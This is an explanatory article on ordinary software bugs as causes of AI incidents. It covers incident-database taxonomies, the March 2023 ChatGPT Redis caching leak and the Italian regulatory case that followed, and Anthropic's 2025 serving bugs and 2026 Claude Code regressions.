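# Conventional software bugs as a cause of AI incidents

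## What the "Software Bug" label means and how incidents get it

A conventional software bug is an error in code written by a programmer that makes the program do something the programmer didn't intend. AI systems contain a lot of code that programmers wrote. Besides a trained model, a chatbot has a website, a login system, databases, a payment page, and the servers and routing that run the model and return its answers (a job engineers call serving). All of this code can break in the same ways as other software. When it does, the news may well report the result as an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm in the real world.

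A learned failure is bad behaviour that comes from what a model learned in training, although the code ran as intended. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites a Tesla whose Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. This can happen when an image model has learned to classify too wide a range of things as yellow lights. It would be a conventional bug if the car recognised the light correctly, but its braking routine read the distance to the car behind instead of the distance to the junction because a programmer had typed the wrong variable name. An engineer could fix that by correcting the line, and retraining the model would not help. In the moon case there may be no line to correct, and the developer has to change the training data or the model.

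Misconfigurations and vulnerabilities are closely related to bugs. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting in a program whose code is otherwise correct, such as a time limit of five seconds where the operator meant fifty. A vulnerability is a flaw that does harm when an attacker exploits it. Many vulnerabilities are bugs, but a bug can do damage without an attacker. A latent bug is present in the code but does no visible harm, sometimes for years, until conditions change. The change or event that makes it take effect is called its trigger.

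### The database and its taxonomies

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of AI incidents, compiled from news stories and other public reports and run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system had some part. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to a tally by MIT's incident tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The word "alleged" is important because editors rely on what journalists, litigants and companies have made public, and as Paeth and colleagues explain, the technical facts are often missing. Some can't be recovered, for instance when a company has lost the device logs.

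The database therefore hosts several taxonomies, which are sets of labels that annotators add to an incident afterwards. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative created one of them, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). It has labels for a system's purpose, how its developers built it, and the technical causes of its failure, which include "Software Bug".

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made two taxonomies for the AI Incident Database, CSETv0 and CSETv1. The later one, CSETv1, mainly classifies harms, for example as tangible (such as an injury) or intangible. CSETv0 has a field for causes within the AI system, and one of its values is "Specification", for behaviour that did not match the true intentions of the designer or operator. That description fits conventional bugs but also many learned failures, so the field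 cannot separate them. GMF's "Software Bug" label could, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that in practice nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the full database.

### From news report to failure cause

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how an annotator can work out a technical cause from a newspaper article, starting with the easiest fact and working towards the hardest. Its worked example is incident 72, which involves machine translation.

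1. The annotator reads the reports and assigns the system's goal, here "Translation". The text alone nearly always settles this.
2. The annotator retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal and looks at the methods that others recorded for them.
3. People with technical expertise contribute what they know about such systems and their usual weaknesses.
4. From the reports, the goal, the earlier cases and this expertise, the annotator infers the likely methods, such as a transformer (the neural network design behind most language models).
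5. The methods then serve as a second search key, which brings up further past incidents.
6. Finally the annotator infers the failure causes, using everything gathered so far together with the causes on record for the similar cases.

Pittaras and McGregor write the last step in the notation of conditional probability, as failure causes given the incident, its goal, its methods, the historical failures and expert knowledge. The notation shows what the judgement should be based on, but nobody calculates a probability.

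The annotator must link each label to one or more snippets, which are passages of the report that justify it, and add a comment explaining the reasoning. The annotator also marks the label "known" if they are almost certain it applies, or "potential" if they think it probably does. Other people can later check the snippets against the label and raise or lower this confidence grade.

The procedure is less helpful for ordinary bugs than for most other causes. Past incidents are a good guide when systems with the same purpose tend to fail in similar ways, as face recognition systems do, but a wrong line in one company's program has no such history. Unless someone has published the actual fault, an annotator who reasons from similar cases will lean towards the causes that earlier annotators chose. The best source for the actual fault is a postmortem, in which the developer explains what went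 wrong, why, and what it changed in response, but most incidents never get one.

Pittaras and McGregor also left the list of labels open, with no fixed set of goals, methods or failures, so that annotators could add terms as needed. Every term is supposed to have a short name and a description of up to 30 words. Searches of the database's public pages, downloadable data and code repository found no description for "Software Bug", no count of the incidents that carry the label and no list of them. Without a description, readers have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, and it is unclear whether annotators would count a misconfiguration as a software bug.

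Some bounds on the number are possible. In 2022 Pittaras and McGregor had annotated 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time, with an average of 3.78 failure causes each. That makes about 155 judgements about causes. Across goals, methods and causes together, slightly more than half of the labels were only "potential". By 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels in a database of more than 750. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, in a copy from July 2026, shows five failure causes for each grade of confidence:

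| Known failure cause | Incidents | Potential failure cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

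"Software Bug" is in neither column. If these are the five most frequent causes, as the falling numbers suggest, it applies to at most 36 incidents as a known cause and at most 15 as a potential one, and possibly far fewer. A low count would not show that bugs are rare, because an incident usually gets several causes, and a label such as "Unsafe Exposure or Access" fits a data leak whether or not a bug caused it.

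### Three entries

Incident 253 in the AI Incident Database illustrates how little information an annotator may have. In 2022, driverless cars from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, repeatedly came to a halt on the streets of San Francisco. The entry is based on four reports. One quotes an eyewitness who saw as many as 20 cars stopped at one corner for about two hours, and another mentions a night when almost 60 stopped. The entry's title attributes the stoppages to a lost connection with the company's server, but qualifies this with "allegedly".

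Even if the allegation is right, the connection could have failed because of a bug in Cruise's code, a wrong network setting, a broken machine or an outage at a telephone company. The cars may even have stopped by design, since stopping is an obvious thing to program for a vehicle that loses contact with its base. The page lists GMF among the applied taxonomies, but in a copy from August 2026 the only visible GMF content is a snippet supporting the goal "Autonomous Driving", with no failure cause. Based on these reports, an annotator could hardly justify listing "Software Bug" as a known cause, and even "potential" would be generous.

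The AI Incident Database's *Incident 297* gives even less detail. A self-driving shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped abruptly from seven miles an hour for no visible reason, and a passenger fell from her seat. The page lists GMF as applied but shows no GMF label.

Incident 516 poses a different problem, because its cause is public. In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details after a fault in a cache (a store of recently used data) mixed up users' data. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 516* includes the words "Reportedly Due to Bug", yet the page had no GMF labels in August 2026. Its only classification was machine-generated, under an MIT taxonomy, and listed the event as a compromise of privacy with "AI" as the responsible entity. The taxonomy also allows "human" and "other", either of which would have described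 a programming error more accurately. Filtering the database by GMF failure cause will therefore miss one of its clearest software bugs, and counting incidents by responsible entity will attribute this one to the AI.

### Does a defect in ordinary software count?

In 2026 Ford recalled about 4.4 million vehicles in the United States because a software defect in a towing module could disable a trailer's lights and brakes. The remedy was a free software update. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news, and its entry *Ford Recalls Over 4 Million Vehicles* classifies the recall as an AI incident. Unlike the products in the earlier entries, the towing module is not something everyone would call AI. A program wrote the entry's summary and its reasons for the classification, and the OECD asks readers not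 to report such text as its official view.

The reasons are weak. They place the bug in "an AI system or advanced software", which leaves open whether the trailer module is AI, and nothing in them shows that the module learned or inferred anything. They also describe a safety risk and potential harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an event that could plausibly lead to harm as an AI hazard and uses "incident" for events that did lead to harm. The recall would therefore be a hazard at most, and only if the module is an AI system. On the evidence in the entry, the bug is an ordinary software defect and should not count.

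There are still good reasons for a wide definition. A leak of payment details does the same harm whether the error was in a cache or a neural network. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) accordingly defines incidents by their effects. The cause is also usually unknown when a report comes in, so a database that admitted only learned failures would have to reject reports before anyone had investigated them. Near misses are informative too, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

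One argument for a narrow definition is that nearly every modern machine contains software, so if "advanced software" is enough, a rise in AI incidents may show little more than a rise in recalls. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, CSET's framework lists four elements that an event must have to qualify as AI harm, which helps to keep out general operational problems. The definition also determines legal duties. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident" within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. The term covers any malfunction of an AI system that leads to death, serious damage or certain other listed harms, so a conventional bug could qualify. California's much narrower SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", among them loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, and few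 programming errors would qualify.

Researchers disagree about how broad the existing definitions are. Sidhu and colleagues call the OECD's definition "more delimited" than the AIID's, whereas Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, describe it as broader and left the OECD monitor out of their study partly for that reason. Both views have some basis, because the OECD definition is narrow in naming specific harms and leaving out near misses, but broad in including harm that an AI system caused only indirectly.

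Much of the dispute depends on what "AI system" refers to. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. The ChatGPT leak meets this requirement if the system is the whole product, including its accounts and cache, but not if it is the language model alone, since the model did not malfunction. The broader reading seems better, because people use whole products and never the model by itself. It still excludes the Ford recall, where nobody has identified a model in the product.

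### What the larger studies count

Two recent studies counted AI incidents by cause, and both have a category for technical faults. Li and colleagues analyzed all 499 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) in the AIID and a similar repository, AIAAIC. Two of them coded the cases by hand, first together on a random tenth and then independently, and settled disagreements by discussion. They could assign several failure modes to one incident. They found use-related failures, above all malicious use such as deepfakes, in 301 incidents, and failures of development and evaluation in 118.

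None of the 14 failure modes in the study is an ordinary bug, partly because of how Li and colleagues arrived at their list. They began with an older taxonomy of engineering failures and derived three more specific modes from its category for implementation failures: hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning, and failure to comply with contextual norms. All three describe a model's output, so a chatbot that produces gibberish belongs under the last of them whether its training went wrong or a programmer broke the code that turns the model's numbers into words.

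Hoffmann covers AI of all kinds. The report derives six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated, then tests them on a new random sample of 200 from the AIID. "AI failures" were the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents, but the term is broad and covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Examples include an Arkansas program that miscalculated home care hours for disabled people and a risk score for criminal defendants that had different error rates for black and white people.

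The two results, 118 in 499 and 89 in 200, measure different quantities, and neither study gives a figure for conventional bugs. One sample is restricted to generative AI and includes many deepfakes, which lower its share of technical faults. The categories also differ. Much of what Hoffmann calls biased output would fall under poor training data for Li and colleagues, who treat it as a design failure. Both studies depend on what the press chose to cover, and Li and colleagues warn that design and development problems are probably underreported, partly because companies have no duty to publish them.

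Engineers' own records look rather different. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examines 150 failures with documented root-cause analyses in systems that combine several AI components. Of these, 97 came from public postmortems and issue trackers of open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports. Hallucination prompted by noisy input accounts for 8.0% of the failures. Chains of timeouts in calls to other programs account for 6.7%, and endless retries or deadlocks for 6.0%. Both problems are also common in software without AI. These shares can't be applied to the AIID, because a failure could qualify for this collection just by setting off an alert to the engineer on duty. But they do suggest that ordinary faults show up more readily when the people who fixed the system write the report.

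## The ChatGPT caching bug of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of a stranger's conversations in their sidebar instead of their own. They posted screenshots on Reddit, and OpenAI took the service offline for nearly ten hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*. At first the leak seemed to involve only titles.

That Friday OpenAI disclosed in a postmortem, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, that the first message of a new conversation might also have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active at about the same time. OpenAI said the bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time. The details included names, email addresses, payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit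 cards, but never a full card number.

Some subscription emails containing these details went to the wrong people, and the page for managing a subscription could display another subscriber's details. Since someone had to open such an email or page to see them, OpenAI believed that very few people's details had been revealed. Its postmortem gives no absolute numbers. OpenAI later told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it had contacted 440 potentially affected people in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users there at the time.

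### How B received A's data

ChatGPT's server kept user information in a cache so that it didn't have to query the main database for every request. The cache ran on Redis, an open-source program, and the server connected to it through redis-py, a library of ready-made Python code.

Opening a new connection to the cache takes time, so the library keeps a set of open connections, called a connection pool, and lends one to each request. When the request finishes, the connection goes back to the pool, and the next request to use it may come from a different user.

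The server also worked asynchronously, sending a request and doing other work until the reply arrived. This lets one program serve many people at once. Replies on a connection don't include the user's name, and the library matches them to requests only by their order. If one reply goes uncollected, later replies on that connection are matched to the wrong requests.

Suppose that A and B are both using ChatGPT:

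1. A opens the site. The server borrows a connection from the pool and asks the cache for A's chat titles.
2. Before the reply arrives, the server cancels the request, perhaps because A has reloaded the page.
3. The cache has already received the request, so it sends A's titles anyway. Nothing collects them, and they stay in the connection.
4. The library returns the connection to the pool as if it were empty.
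5. B opens the site, and the server uses the same connection to ask for B's titles. It reads the first reply in line, which is A's.
6. The server needed a list of titles and has received one, so it displays A's titles in B's sidebar.

B's own titles are now waiting in the connection for whoever comes next. A programmer with the username drago-balto, in *Off by 1*, a bug report to the makers of redis-py, demonstrated this with a short test. The test stored the word "foo" under the name "foo" and "bar" under the name "bar", cancelled a request for "foo" midway, and then sent three more requests over the same connection:

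| Request | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Get "bar" | "bar" | "foo" |
| Check that the cache responds | Success | Failure |
| Get "foo" | "foo" | "PONG", the reply to the check |

The check failed because the library was looking for "PONG" and got "bar".

Most mix-ups in ChatGPT produced an error message and no leak, because the stray reply was usually of the wrong type. If B had requested subscription details, the code handling the request could not have processed a list of chat titles, and B would have had to try again. If a cache held ten types of data that users requested equally often, a stray reply would be of the right type only about one time in ten. When the type did match, the server detected no error.

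### The bug, the trigger and the missing check

The bug was in redis-py, which put connections back into the pool with unread replies in them. It stayed hidden as long as programs rarely cancelled a request at the wrong moment. Chronial (2019), in *Connections are left in an invalid state on interrupt*, pointed out that the developers had fixed a similar fault in 2013 and then accidentally undone the fix in version 3.0.0.

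OpenAI triggered the bug at 1 a.m. on 20 March, when its engineers made a server change that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled requests. The postmortem doesn't describe the change. A commenter on the tech forum Hacker News suggested that few other products cancel requests often enough to run into the bug, which would explain why ChatGPT seemed to be the only one affected.

The trigger probably made an existing leak much larger. OpenAI said a few emails might have gone to the wrong people before 20 March, but it had confirmed no cases. On Hacker News, one user said they had reproduced the fault two or three times in January by reloading the page before ChatGPT could answer. Another had reported seeing strangers' conversation titles seven or eight weeks earlier, and a third had posted about them on OpenAI's forum on 16 March. These are recollections by anonymous users, but reloading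 a page is a plausible way to cancel a request at the wrong moment.

Two commenters also recalled an earlier explanation, that the model had made up the strange titles after receiving empty input. Another user objected that the lists on Reddit were too coherent for that, since some were entirely in Japanese and others entirely in Chinese. If the recollection is right, someone had mistaken a conventional bug for a fault in the model's learned behavior. This mistake is easy to make with a chatbot, because chatbots are known to invent text and an invented title looks much like a stranger's real one.

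Even with the bug and the trigger, a simple check could have prevented the leak. The server could have stored a user ID with each cached item and compared it with the ID of the user making the request. OpenAI later added such checks. Some commenters on Hacker News thought the library should verify that a reply belongs to the request. Others replied that storage software should not decide who may see what, and that most systems check permissions once, when a request first comes in. Both points are reasonable, but only OpenAI's code could identify the user making the request, so OpenAI was responsible for protecting users from each other. The missing check was an omitted safeguard rather than a bug in the strict sense, because that part of the code did what its programmers intended.

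The same gap helps explain why the exposure lasted nine hours. An automatic alarm can count error messages, which must have increased that night, but it can't detect a well-formed page with the wrong person's data unless someone has written a test for that.

A wrong Redis setting can have quite different effects from the caching bug. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT became unavailable on 15 March, in a year its note omits, because the service had moved to a new group of Redis servers with a wrong limit on the number of connections. OpenAI mentions no leak and no connection with the caching bug.

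### An incomplete first fix

According to a commenter on Hacker News, the bug report with the "foo" and "bar" test dates from 17 March, three days before the outage. The redis-py developers released a first fix on about 22 March. OpenAI wrote in the postmortem that the bug "has now been fixed".

The first fix was incomplete. The next day, drago-balto (2023) reported in *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open* that the patch protected only pipelines, which are batches of commands that a program sends together. Single commands could still leave a reply behind. To show this, drago-balto placed a relay between the library and a Redis server. The relay delayed all data by a tenth of a second so that the test could reliably cancel a request midway. Version 4.5.3, which contained the first fix, failed the test, and version 4.5.4 passed. The developers also prepared fixes for older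 versions.

OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, covers the original flaw and notes that the first patches changed only pipelines. A separate entry, GitLab's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023), covers the remaining flaw and attributes it to the incomplete fix. OSV rates the original flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low", but that score applies to the library in general. Swapped replies would do little harm in a program that caches share prices, whereas ChatGPT's cache held personal data.

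OpenAI also wrote that the bug affected only the client for Redis Cluster, which spreads a cache over several servers. This was too narrow, because both of drago-balto's tests used the ordinary client with a single server. By 24 March, OpenAI had its own checks in place, which would have caught a stray reply even if the library was not fully repaired, so this does not mean that ChatGPT kept leaking after that date.

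### Did OpenAI blame the library?

OpenAI began its postmortem by attributing the outage to "a bug in an open-source library". Some programmers on Hacker News considered this unfair. One pointed out that the library's licence offers no warranty, so a company that builds a commercial product on it has to do its own testing. They also noted that OpenAI mentioned open source in the first line but thanked the Redis developers only at the end. Others replied that the bug was in the library, and that naming it was useful to everyone else who depended on it.

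Contrary to the complaint, OpenAI did disclose the facts in its postmortem, but the complaint is right about the emphasis. OpenAI apologised, wrote that it "fell short" of its users' expectations, and acknowledged that its own change had caused the spike. However, the change comes last in a list of nine technical points, and OpenAI never states outright that a check was missing, so readers have to infer this from the list of improvements.

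The emphasis may have had some effect, as the Garante later counted "a bug in an open-source library" among its reasons for rating the breach as minor. Engadget made a different mistake when it wrote that a user had been able to "exploit" the bug. People saw strangers' data just by using the site, without attacking it.

### The Italian order, fine and appeal

The Garante opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, and soon widened it beyond the bug. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about the use of their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI took nine measures, none of which concerned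 the cache. They included publishing a privacy notice and letting people object to the use of their data for training. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the order with quick results, including an opt-out from training and an age verification system.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €9 million was for the problems with training data, information and age checks, and €5.68 million was for failing to run a public information campaign as ordered. The remaining €320,000, about 2% of the total, was for not reporting the leak to the Garante, rather than for the leak itself.

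The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies 72 hours to report a breach that puts people at risk. OpenAI reported this breach to the Irish data protection authority on 23 March 2023. It argued that it was about to open a subsidiary in Ireland and had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would inform the others. Italy's Garante replied that OpenAI had no office in the EU on that date, so the Irish authority had no jurisdiction. It still treated the report, the quick repair and the small number of people affected as reasons for leniency.

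OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the entire decision, again on grounds of jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed over the case. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken any rules.

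*Establish, Then Escape*, an article announced on the European Law Blog, calls the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to consider the question. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary from June, expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, including the one about the unreported breach. The timeline accompanying Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment, and neither it nor the ADVANT Nctm commentary mentions a further appeal by the Garante. Unless the Garante has appealed, the fine is void and the allegations remain undecided.

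### Chat exposures in 2026

Other products exposed private conversations in 2026, or could have, for different reasons. *Yapay zeka hatası özel sohbetleri sızdırdı* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, reported that in August people found conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude through Google and Bing searches, including some about legal problems or sex. Users had created public links to share these chats. Anthropic had asked search engines not to visit the pages, but had left out the "noindex" tag, which tells them not to list a page in their results. Google removed the results quickly, but hundreds of chats remained visible on Bing for some time.

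Sabah calls this a fault in Claude, but the 2023 caching bug gave people data that belonged to somebody else, whereas Claude's server gave visitors the page they had asked for, which anyone with the link was supposed to be able to read. People's chats turned up on Google because the method used to keep the links out of search results was inadequate. That is closer to a misconfiguration than to a bug.

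InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes a vulnerability that the security team Parameter Labs found in ChatGPT's web version. An attacker could have prepared a shared chat that gave access to the private conversations of anyone who opened it while logged in. As in 2023, the weak point involved a library that OpenAI had built into its product. Parameter Labs tested the attack only on its own accounts. The team reported the problem on 18 October and received $5,000 from OpenAI. The vulnerability remained until 26 October.

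302.ai, a service that offers access to many AI models in one place, left a database unprotected on the internet. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* that chat records were among the exposed files. No code had to malfunction for this to happen. An open database is usually a misconfiguration, which the operator can correct by restricting access.

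## Faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the ChatGPT caching bug, which showed people the wrong data, some ordinary software faults make a model's answers worse. This happened twice to Anthropic's Claude models. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude had become "significantly dumber" and ignored its own plans, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*. In March and April 2026, users made similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both times, Anthropic traced the decline to software around the models. The models' weights, the numbers learned in training, had not changed.

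In 2024, Anthropic employee Jason Clinton saw no way for Claude's answers to get worse. Replying to complaints about Claude 3, Clinton wrote that tens of thousands of servers loaded the same frozen file and ran "exactly the same software", in a comment that the developer Simon Willison reprinted on a blog. But an unchanging file guarantees unchanging answers only if the software also stays the same, and the software changed in 2025.

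### How code picks the next token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Separate code, written by programmers, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens:

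- "Paris", 90%
- "located", 6%
- "Lyon", 3%
- "Rome", 1%

A real vocabulary contains many thousands of very unlikely tokens, and drawing from all of them would occasionally produce nonsense. Claude's servers therefore use top-p sampling. The code starts with the most likely token, adds up the probabilities in descending order, and discards the tokens that remain once the total reaches a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, "Paris", "located" and "Lyon" stay in the draw and "Rome" drops out. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the code always takes the most likely token.

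Anthropic runs this process on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimised code, and the company has to check that the answers are equally good on all three. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in this system that overlapped in late August.

### Short requests on long-context servers

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing code began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. These servers were set up for a coming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing (how requests are spread across servers) that unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In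 the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The harm was uneven because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had landed on a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic did not publish how many misrouted messages each of them had, so the 30% figure does not separate users who had one from users who had many. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were affected much less. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

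Anthropic also did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Some techniques for extending a context window reduce quality on short texts, which may be the reason. Engineers fixed the routing code on 4 September and finished deploying the fix to all platforms on 18 September.

### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong configuration on its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers received code with obvious syntax errors. Top-p sampling does not protect against this, because it removes tokens with a low probability and the fault had made the probability high. In the example above, this would be like "Rome" rising from 1% to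 60%.

The misconfiguration affected the models Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. In August, Anthropic had admitted that a faulty rollout of its serving software degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*). The dates match, so this was probably the same fault.

Anthropic calls all three faults "infrastructure bugs", although it describes this one as a misconfiguration. The postmortem doesn't give enough detail to tell which term is more accurate. "Misconfiguration" is better if the optimisation works properly under the right settings, but if the setting switched on an optimisation that contained a programming error, the fault was a bug that the setting triggered.

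### A compiler bug that dropped the best token

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a particular chip. XLA, the compiler for Google's TPUs, contained a bug whose effects Anthropic had accidentally masked since December 2024.

That month, engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround and later found that rounding was a cause. Claude's models calculate probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's processors are built for a more precise 32-bit format, and XLA converts some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Rounding can change results substantially. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting that number, which leaves 0 instead of 0.1.

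Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012, which rounds to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one step finds the highest probability at 32 bits, and a later step searches the 16-bit values for a token with at least that probability, it finds none, and the most probable token is dropped.

In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding problem. Its engineers also removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a second error, in an operation called approximate top-k.

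Top-k means finding the k most likely tokens. An exact search is slow for a large model because the probabilities are spread over dozens of chips. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method from 2022, which splits the list into groups, takes the most likely token from each group, and sorts only those. With k = 2, the method might split the four tokens into two groups, "Paris" with "located" and "Lyon" with "Rome". The table shows each token's chance of selection after the code has discarded all but k tokens and scaled the remaining probabilities up to total 100%.

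| Token | Model's probability | Exact top 2 | Approximate top 2 | Approximate top 2 with the best token dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 90% | 93.8% | 96.8% | 0% |
| "located" | 6% | 6.2% | 0% | 66.7% |
| "Lyon" | 3% | 0% | 3.2% | 33.3% |
| "Rome" | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the shortcut works correctly, it can drop a likely token that shares a group with a more likely one, as happens to "located" here. It never drops the most likely token overall, because that token is always the most likely in its group. The bug broke this guarantee. In the last column, the code wrongly returns "located" as the most likely token in the first group, and the wrong answer "Lyon" now comes up one time in three. This specific error is invented, because Anthropic didn't publish which step inside the operation failed, but the real bug did drop the most likely token.

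The operation failed only for certain model configurations and certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran just before or after it, and on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same code gave the right answer on an ordinary processor. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code there as a precaution. It then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough by then.

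Better tests might have caught the compiler bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests" (small automatic checks of single pieces of code). Theorem Labs later used the bug to demonstrate a testing technique, and reported that tests generated from the operation's specification alone would have found it. They knew in advance which operation was broken, which makes the search much easier, but the rule that the most likely token must be in the result is simple to test.

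### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code lets a Claude model read a programmer's files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from 23 April 2026, attributes that spring's complaints about Claude Code's quality to three changes in the product. The API, through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude, was unaffected.

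On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium". Models usually give better answers when they reason for longer, but some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. The company explained the change in a message inside the product. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

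On 26 March, Anthropic released the change that contained the bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers cache conversations so that the next request takes less processing, and remove them after a period of inactivity. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the server had to process the whole conversation again. Engineers decided to shorten the conversation in these cases by clearing the old reasoning once.

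Once triggered, a bug in Anthropic's code cleared Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so each new request kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. Because the conversation kept changing, the cache also stopped being useful, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

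On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's own instructions. Claude was to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final response unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. When engineers ran a wider set of tests during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

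### Bugs and bad decisions

Only the fault in clearing old reasoning was a bug. The engineers meant the code to clear it once, but the code did so repeatedly. The effort setting and the instruction to be brief worked as planned, making Claude reason less and write less, but Anthropic had misjudged how much this would lower the quality of its answers.

The definition of a bug is only useful if "intended" refers to what the programmer wanted the code to do, rather than what the company hoped to gain from it. Otherwise, every disappointing product decision would be a bug. Anthropic never intended any of the three changes to make Claude worse at programming, but only one was a bug by this definition. Engineers fixed it by making the code match their design, while undoing the other two changes meant giving up the design.

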